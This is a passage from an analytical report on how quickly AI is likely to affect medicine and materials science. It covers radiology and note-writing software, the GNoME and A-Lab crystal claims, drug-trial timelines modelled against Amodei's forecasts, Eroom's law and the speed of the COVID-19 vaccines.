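Note-writing software has spread much faster. In 2025, 73% of US hospitals used AI to turn recordings of appointments into clinical notes. The share using any generative AI, which produces new text or images, rose from 32% to 77% in a year. Some of that rise may come from changes in the survey, because the share with predictive AI built into their records system supposedly fell from 71% to 57% over the same period. Rapid growth is still plausible, because note-writing software generally doesn't need FDA clearance and doctors can tell within days whether it saves them time.

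Wide use of AI doesn't guarantee that it saves much work. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, but it had not reduced radiologists' workloads overall. It was most commonly used to point out features on scans that a radiologist still had to read. AI saved so much work in MASAI because it removed the second reading for many women. AI also outlines tumors and organs before radiotherapy, and 76% of the UK cancer centers using it this way said it reduced their workload.

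### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern image-reading AI, would outperform them within five years, but added that "it might be 10 years", as The New Republic quotes him. Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes the prediction about performance from the advice to stop training. AI could have become better at reading scans without making radiologists unnecessary.

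The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% over the next decade, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The UK is short of 2,300 radiologists. Radiology training takes five or six years, so a halt in 2016 would have reduced the supply of new radiologists from about 2021 and made these shortages worse.

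The prediction about accuracy is harder to judge because Hinton didn't say what "better" meant or which scans counted. AI might outperform radiologists at one task and fail at another. MASAI doesn't show whether AI is more accurate than radiologists, because radiologists read the mammograms in both groups. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out that even an AI system that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a person wouldn't.

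In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Recursion's co-founder defended his promise of 100 drugs the same way. But in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton said his original forecast was that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. If "completely obvious" meant a 95% chance, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

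Hinton gave two main reasons for the error. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. Most radiologists also advise other doctors, and some perform procedures. He also said that cheaper, faster reading leads doctors to order more scans. If AI lets each radiologist read 20% more scans but the number of scans rises by 25%, hospitals need about 4% more radiologists (1.25 / 1.20 ≈ 1.04). US caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, though an aging population and wider insurance coverage also contributed.

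Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so under current rules even a perfect program couldn't replace that physician. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gave no date, so nobody can score his new forecast.

### Crystals predicted and crystals made

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading* reports that DeepMind predicted 380,000 of them to be stable and suggested uses in superconductors, supercomputers and batteries. A stable crystal is one that should not break down into other compounds. GNoME estimated which candidates would be stable, and the team checked the most promising ones with density functional theory, a method of calculating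 a material's energy from quantum mechanics. The team then fed the results back into GNoME to improve its next predictions.

Stability is only one of the properties a useful material needs. A battery maker also needs a way to produce the crystal, and the crystal has to conduct well, survive thousands of charges and cost less than the alternatives. A GNoME prediction is therefore closer to a molecule that might block the kidney protein than to a finished drug.

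404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI* reports that, according to DeepMind, scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Even 900 would be 0.24% of the 380,000 predicted materials. Chemists have not tried to make most of the others, so this percentage is not a success rate. It is unclear how many of these scientists used GNoME's predictions. A compound made once in a laboratory is also far from being a product.

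Critics questioned whether many of the crystals counted as materials. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri at the University of California, Santa Barbara, noted that more than 18,000 contained very scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, and doubted that these compounds could ever be useful, according to Briefly's *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?*. Other predictions reused known structures with different elements, which DeepMind said was deliberate. The radioactive compounds make up at most about 5% of the stable set, so removing them would still leave more candidates than chemists could test.

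A second project announced at the same time, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab, tried to make predicted compounds. It learned from tens of thousands of papers how chemists make inorganic compounds, then devised recipes for its targets, as Nature describes. It identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays reveals how atoms are arranged. But a mixture of two known crystals can look like one new crystal, as Helix (2026) explains, and outside chemists doubted some of A-Lab's identifications.

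Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* in January 2026. After checking the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, according to Briefly's *Author Correction*. They clarified that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily to science. The corrected result is good evidence that a robot can make compounds it has no recipe for, but much weaker evidence that AI has discovered new materials. The team didn't show that any of the 36 was useful.

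Kristin Persson, who worked on A-Lab, told *Nature* that anyone not using these methods within a couple of years would fall behind. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI cannot succeed in materials science without chemical expertise, because the field has too little data and making materials is too complex.

### The causes of delay compared

The main obstacle differs between fields, so a forecaster shouldn't apply one field's lag to another.

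| | New drug | Software that reads scans | Software that writes notes | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Approval after years of trials | Clearance, often within months | Usually none | Depends on the use |
| Proof of benefit | Needed before sale | Often missing at clearance | Users can judge time saved | Tests in a working product |
| Payment | Insurers decide after approval | Rarely separate | Hospital pays to save time | Buyer compares cost and performance |
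| Manufacture | Must be consistent and safe | Copying is almost free | Copying is almost free | Often a major obstacle |

The safest forecast for medical software is that clearances will continue, but their growth may be slowing. Authorizations rose by an average of 35% a year from 2016 to 2025, and at that rate would reach about 450 in 2026. The FDA's list has 181 for the first half of the year, only five more than in the first half of 2025. Late additions will probably raise that figure, but a full-year total of 350 to 400 looks more likely than 450.

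Software that saves staff time can spread within a year or two, especially if it needs no clearance. Devices that use generative AI to interpret scans may take longer, because the FDA (2026) was still collecting comments in October on how to regulate them. Evidence that these tools improve health will take longer still. A screening trial as slow as MASAI that began in 2027 would report its main result in late 2031. The number of radiologists is unlikely to fall over the next few years while hospitals can't fill their vacancies. In the UK, demand for complex scans grew by 9% between 2024 and 2025 while the workforce grew by 4.3%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 Clinical Radiology Workforce Census Report*. AI would have to raise each radiologist's output by about 4.5% a year to stop that gap from widening.

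Within a few years, AI will likely predict more new materials and robots will likely make more compounds. Products are much harder to forecast, because the number of predicted crystals is almost no guide to how many a factory could make at a price buyers would pay. A better early sign would be a manufacturer testing one of the crystals in a working battery.

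## What the time lags imply for AI's near-term effect on medicine

A typical drug spends longer in human trials than in the laboratory and regulatory review combined. At the usual pace, a drug that enters its first trial in 2027 will reach the market in 2036. Before then, AI that finds drugs faster or in greater numbers will add few approvals, and AI can do more by shortening trials and raising the share of drugs that pass them. People who expect AI to end most diseases within a decade and people who call that impossible disagree mainly about how short trials can get.

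### A model of the drug pipeline

Suppose a new drug takes 5 years of laboratory work, 8 years of human trials and 1 year of review, for a total of 14 years. These round numbers are close to the real ones in OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), which gives 12 to 15 years for the whole path, a median of 8.3 years for trials, and 9.9 months for FDA review. If AI cuts the laboratory work from 5 years to 2, the total falls by 21%, from 14 years to 11.

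Doubling BIO's 28.9% success rate in Phase 2 would double the number of approvals if the extra drugs did as well in Phase 3 and review as the others. But each drug would still take 14 years.

The table compares such changes by showing how many approvals each would add if it began in January 2027. The figures are based on a hypothetical 1,000 projects entering Phase 1 every year and spending 2 years there, 3 in Phase 2, 3 in Phase 3 and 1 in review. At BIO's success rates, 79 projects a year would win approval. With no change, there would be 316 approvals from 2027 to the end of 2030, 711 by the end of 2035 and 1,501 by the end of 2045.

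| Change | Extra by 2030 | Extra by 2035 | Extra by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New projects need 2 years of laboratory work, not 5 | 0 | 0 | 237 |
| Twice as many candidates, with the capacity to test them | 0 | 0 | 790 |
| Phase 2 success doubles for drugs entering Phase 2 | 0 | 158 | 948 |
| Each new trial takes 20% less time | 47 | 126 | 126 |
| Each new trial takes half the time | 119 | 316 | 316 |
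| Review takes 6 months, not 12 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Halving trial length adds the most approvals by 2030 and by 2035. By 2045 a higher success rate yields far more, because it adds approvals every year, while shorter trials bring approvals forward only once. Together, the two changes would add 790 approvals by 2035, more than the sum of their separate effects, 474, because shorter trials let more of the better drugs finish by then.

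The zeros in the table should be small numbers, because some drugs are developed much faster than average. A treatment that entered trials in 2027 and moved as quickly as Casgevy could reach patients by 2032.

Extra candidates also need patients, hospitals and money for trials. If companies had 2,000 candidates a year but could still test only 1,000, the backlog would grow by 1,000 a year. After three years, a new candidate would wait three years for its first trial, which would cancel the time saved in the laboratory. Companies could test the most promising candidates first, but specialists and models have not been good at predicting which drugs will pass Phase 2. Extra trial capacity is also useless without candidates to fill it, unless companies have shelved good drugs because they couldn't afford to test them.

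If companies had dropped none of the 117 AI-discovered drugs counted in 2026, and BIO's success rates applied from the phase each had reached, about 17 would win approval, most of them by 2035. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would raise that to about 29. The FDA alone approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so even 29 would be a small share of the new drugs approved by 2035.

### Amodei's argument for faster progress

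Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case that the historical lags will soon stop applying. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" first exists. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

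He starts from the idea that such a system would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and directing experiments, rather than just analyzing data. He then claims that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, such as CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.

Amodei thinks more intelligence would speed up these discoveries because a small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them at the same time. He therefore guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as fast, but doubts that it could make them 100 times as fast, because experiments take time and some have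 to follow others.

These claims about discovery are plausible, but discoveries can take years to reach patients. CRISPR took 11 years to go from gene-editing tool to medicine. If AI found ten equally good tools in 2027 and the lag were the same, the first medicines based on them would arrive in 2038.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. He expects drugs that work very well to need about a year from start to finish, with "a few tries" to get them right. His forecast depends heavily on how many tries are needed. Suppose the first two drugs for a disease fail and the third succeeds, and each design depends on what the last one did in patients. At a year per attempt, the cure takes 3 years. At the usual pace, even if AI designs each drug overnight, the two failures take 5 years each to get through Phase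 2 and the success takes 9 years to reach approval, for a total of 19 years.

He also argues that people generally use effective medicines once they exist. That is truer of drugs than of the cancer control practices that took an average of 15 years to reach half of patients.

Amodei has since become more cautious about trials. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". He pointed out that COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio, which has had a vaccine for 50 years. Later in 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process. He warned that without reform, AI would "simply jam or overload this system", as in the backlog example.

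The deadline in his public forecasts has barely moved, but the claim has become stronger. In September he repeated the range of five to ten years, as reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026). In November he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* The 2024 essay had described a fast scenario in which these changes came 7 to 12 years after it was published, between 2031 and 2036, but it had expected some rare cancers to persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's to be hard to reverse.

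*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei was addressing investors in Anthropic's share offering, and that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and several doctors called the timeline impossible. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review agreed, because drugs typically spend seven years in human testing. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such forecasts "complete BS". He said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms and that none had independently produced a viable drug.

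Leiden's experience covers only the AI tools Vertex tried, and better ones may succeed. The length of trials is a better objection because it applies however good AI becomes at design. "Impossible" may be too strong for a single disease, since a cure could already be in early trials. But for all four groups of diseases to be "relics" by late 2036, companies would need most of the cures in trials by 2027, or trials would have to become much shorter. Most patients would also have to get the treatments soon after approval.

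### How much better drugs could shorten trials

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster, argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to test it. Teslo quotes Amodei as predicting one-year trials in the Patel interview. In the transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, but Amodei made a similar allowance in his essay, so the criticism still applies.

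Drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, usually pass Phase 3 trials, but companies have largely stayed away from the disease because proving that the drugs work costs too much. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. But researchers have to wait for patients to break bones, which few do in any year, so the trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

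Amodei is right that more effective drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Suppose the kidney drug's Phase 3 trial needs 1,000 patients, hospitals can recruit 50 a month, and each patient takes part for two years:

| | Patients | Recruitment | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
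| Original drug | 1,000 | 20 months | 24 months | 44 months |
| Drug twice as effective | 250 | 5 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| Twice as effective, measured at six months | 250 | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |

Doubling the drug's effect shortens the trial by a third. Increasing the effect further would save at most another five months, because the last patient still has to take the drug for two years. To finish within a year, the trial also needs an endpoint that can be measured earlier.

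Smaller trials also provide less evidence about safety. In the 250-patient trial, about 125 people would take the drug. If none of them had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 2.4% (3 divided by 125). That risk might be acceptable in a drug for a deadly cancer, but not in a pill that millions of people would take for decades. Regulators could approve the drug and require further monitoring, which would get it to patients sooner but expose more of them to unknown risks.

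An earlier endpoint is usually a surrogate, such as a blood test or scan that predicts how patients will do later. AI could help find surrogates by analyzing data from many trials. But regulators have to be convinced that a surrogate predicts real benefit, and Teslo reports that convincing them took 12 years for bone density in osteoporosis. The main obstacles were scattered data, a lack of funding and an unclear approval process. If work on another surrogate began in 2027 and took as long, any company could use it from 2039, including for drugs developed without AI.

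AI will probably help patients sooner in diseases where trials already produce results quickly. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that private investment in research on blood cancers was 112% higher than on solid tumors. The FDA relied on short-term surrogate endpoints for about 92% of its blood cancer approvals, but only about half of those for solid tumors. Each year saved in getting a treatment to market was associated with 7% to 23% more investment. If AI makes discovery cheap for all diseases but trials for Alzheimer's or aging remain slow, companies may put even more of their money into cancer.

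A shortage of human data is another reason to doubt that AI will soon make drugs that almost always work. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which imperfectly predict how patients will respond. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Building Access to Tomorrow's Medicines* (2025), company scientists said that much of the useful data is private and that researchers rarely publish their failures. Companies could share more of their data, but the only way to find out how people respond to a new kind of drug is to give it to them, so AI can learn about those responses only as fast as trials produce results.

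Small early trials could supply that data sooner, and Teslo wants the US to copy Australia's rules for them. Most early trials there need approval from an ethics committee, while the regulator is only notified and can step in later. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones. Starting sooner would save only months for any one drug, but a company would save that time again whenever it went back to the laboratory with new results.

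Finding new uses for existing drugs is the most promising shortcut before 2035. Baricitinib went from an AI system's proposal to full FDA approval for COVID-19 in just over two years. In the model, a repurposed drug skips the laboratory work and Phase 1, so approval takes 7 years instead of 14, and an idea from 2027 could reach patients in 2034. Doctors can often prescribe an approved drug for another disease even sooner, though insurers may not pay for it. But few companies will fund a large trial of an older drug that any company can copy, because the results would also help their competitors.

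### AI in trials and drug review so far

Companies already use AI in clinical trials, but there is little evidence on how much time it saves. At the National Academies workshop in February 2025, the president of the biotech company GondolaBio said that companies were using it to find and enroll suitable patients and to write large parts of trial protocols. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, said in late 2026 that the company used AI "for everything", including summarizing thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. Boshoff hopes to double the number of promising drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage trials, but he said, according to Newsroom America, that this "isn't solved in a day by AI."

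OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the trial period by more than 20%. A 20% cut would take 1.6 years off the model's 8-year trial period and add about 126 approvals by 2035. The estimate is a forecast, and OpenAI sells AI to drug companies. Before these tools were common, the average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. Faster recruitment could reverse that trend. For the kidney drug, recruiting twice as fast would cut the original 44-month trial to 34 months, or by 23%, so a 20% reduction is believable for trials in which recruitment takes up much of the time.

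The FDA began using AI in its own reviews in May 2025. That December, it approved AIM-NASH, an AI tool for assessing liver disease, for use in drug trials. More consistent measurements could reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but each patient would still have to take the drug for just as long.

Faster review can't save much more time, because the FDA has cut reviews from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Macias (2026), in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, reports an estimate that approving drugs one year sooner would be worth more than $10 trillion to consumers and producers. Even instant review would save less than a year, so some of that gain would have to come from shorter trials.

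Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI methods in place of some tests. His suggestions include predicting toxicity without testing several animal species, choosing doses by simulation, and using past patients' data to replace part of the control group. In the kidney trial, replacing half of the 500 control patients would cut recruitment from 20 months to 15. But past patients may have been sicker or had worse care, which could make a useless drug look good. Setting standards early makes sense because it would waste little effort if the methods failed and could save years of unnecessary testing if they worked.

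### Better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug companies have had much better laboratory tools before. DNA sequencing improved about a billionfold, and combinatorial chemistry, which makes many compounds at once, improved about 800-fold. Yet the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. This is equivalent to halving every nine years for 57 years. Jack Scannell and colleagues named the trend "Eroom's law", reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

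Austin argues that the tools mainly added material at the start of drug development. The Human Genome Project supplied more targets, combinatorial chemistry more compounds, and automated screening more candidates. But that process has more than 20 steps, and only 10% to 70% of projects pass many of them. If 70% passed each of 20 steps, fewer than one project in 1,000 would survive. Starting twice as many projects would double the survivors but also the failures to pay for, so output per dollar would hardly change.

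AI could save more on trials by raising success rates in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. Santoro (2026) puts the average cost of a trial at $4 million for Phase 1, $13 million for Phase 2, and $20 million or often far more for Phase 3. At BIO's success rates and $20 million per Phase 3 trial, companies spend about $174 million on trials for each approval. Raising Phase 1 success from 52% to the 87.5% seen in AI-discovered drugs would save 12% of that, while doubling Phase 2 success would save 39%. Both percentages would be smaller if Phase 3 trials cost more, but doubling Phase 2 success would still save more than three times as much as the Phase 1 improvement.

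New drugs now have to compete with older ones that are effective and cheap, and regulators ask for more evidence than they did in 1950, so output per dollar might have fallen further without better laboratory tools. That measure also tracks cost rather than speed. Still, the decline is a good reason not to treat a surge in AI-designed candidates as a sign that approvals will surge too. A sustained rise in Phase 2 success would be much better evidence that AI differs from earlier tools.

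### How COVID-19 vaccines were so fast

Amodei's main example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March. The FDA authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine in December, nine months after that first dose and eleven months after the genome's publication, and authorized Moderna's a week later. These were emergency authorizations, and Pfizer's vaccine did not get full approval until August 2021.

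Companies saved most of this time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined Phases 2 and 3 in one trial, and Moderna started Phase 3 while still following volunteers from earlier trials. Manufacturers made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators examined data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Governments paid for some of the work and promised to buy doses, which greatly reduced the companies' risk.

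Other conditions were unusual. Researchers had worked on mRNA for decades and had learned from earlier coronaviruses which protein to target, so most of the laboratory work was over before the pandemic began. COVID-19 was also spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people recorded 170 cases in under four months. If the disease had been a tenth as common, collecting as many cases would have taken roughly ten times as long. The vaccine's effect also appeared within weeks and was very large, with 162 of the cases in the placebo group and only 8 in the vaccine group.

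The kidney drug has none of these advantages, but its developer could still overlap phases if it accepted the risk. If companies started every Phase 3 trial before seeing the Phase 2 results, 71% of those trials would test drugs that went on to fail Phase 2. If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate, this would fall to 42%. Companies can take more risks to save time when they expect a drug to work, so a drug's chance of success and the length of its trials are more closely linked than Teslo suggests. Overlapping phases would still expose more patients to drugs that fail than waiting for the Phase 2 results would.

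### When to keep the historical lags

The past lags are still the best starting point for forecasting a new molecule that treats a slowly progressing disease. A forecaster can reduce the laboratory stage to two or three years if the company has shown that it works that fast, but should allow the usual eight years for trials and one for review. Cutting those eight years by much would require results from completed trials, not just a company's plans.

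The lag should be shorter for a drug with a large effect that shows within weeks or months, especially if regulators already accept an early endpoint. Casgevy's five years in trials and review is a reasonable guide for a one-time treatment of a severe genetic disease. A forecast for a new use of an existing drug should leave out the laboratory stage and Phase 1. These adjustments depend on the disease and the evidence regulators require, so forecasters should not apply them to a drug just because AI designed it.

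In a few cases, forecasters should drop the usual lag. An updated vaccine that uses a proven design doesn't have to repeat decades of research, and in an emergency it may need only months. In early 2025, doctors and scientists developed a personalized CRISPR treatment for one infant in six months, according to OpenAI. A treatment for a single patient doesn't need a trial with hundreds of people, so this case doesn't show how long a treatment for a common disease would take.

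Faster approval doesn't by itself speed up adoption, so forecasters should estimate adoption separately. In the Patel interview, Amodei said he worried most about people in developing countries, and added that even someone in rural Mississippi might not get a cure. A drug that needs specialized hospitals or costs too much could reach few patients for years after approval.

The kidney drug should have its Phase 2 result next year. If it passes and goes straight into Phase 3, approval would come in 2031, based on the model's estimates of three years for the trial and one for review. If AI shortened Phase 3 by 20%, approval would come about seven months earlier.
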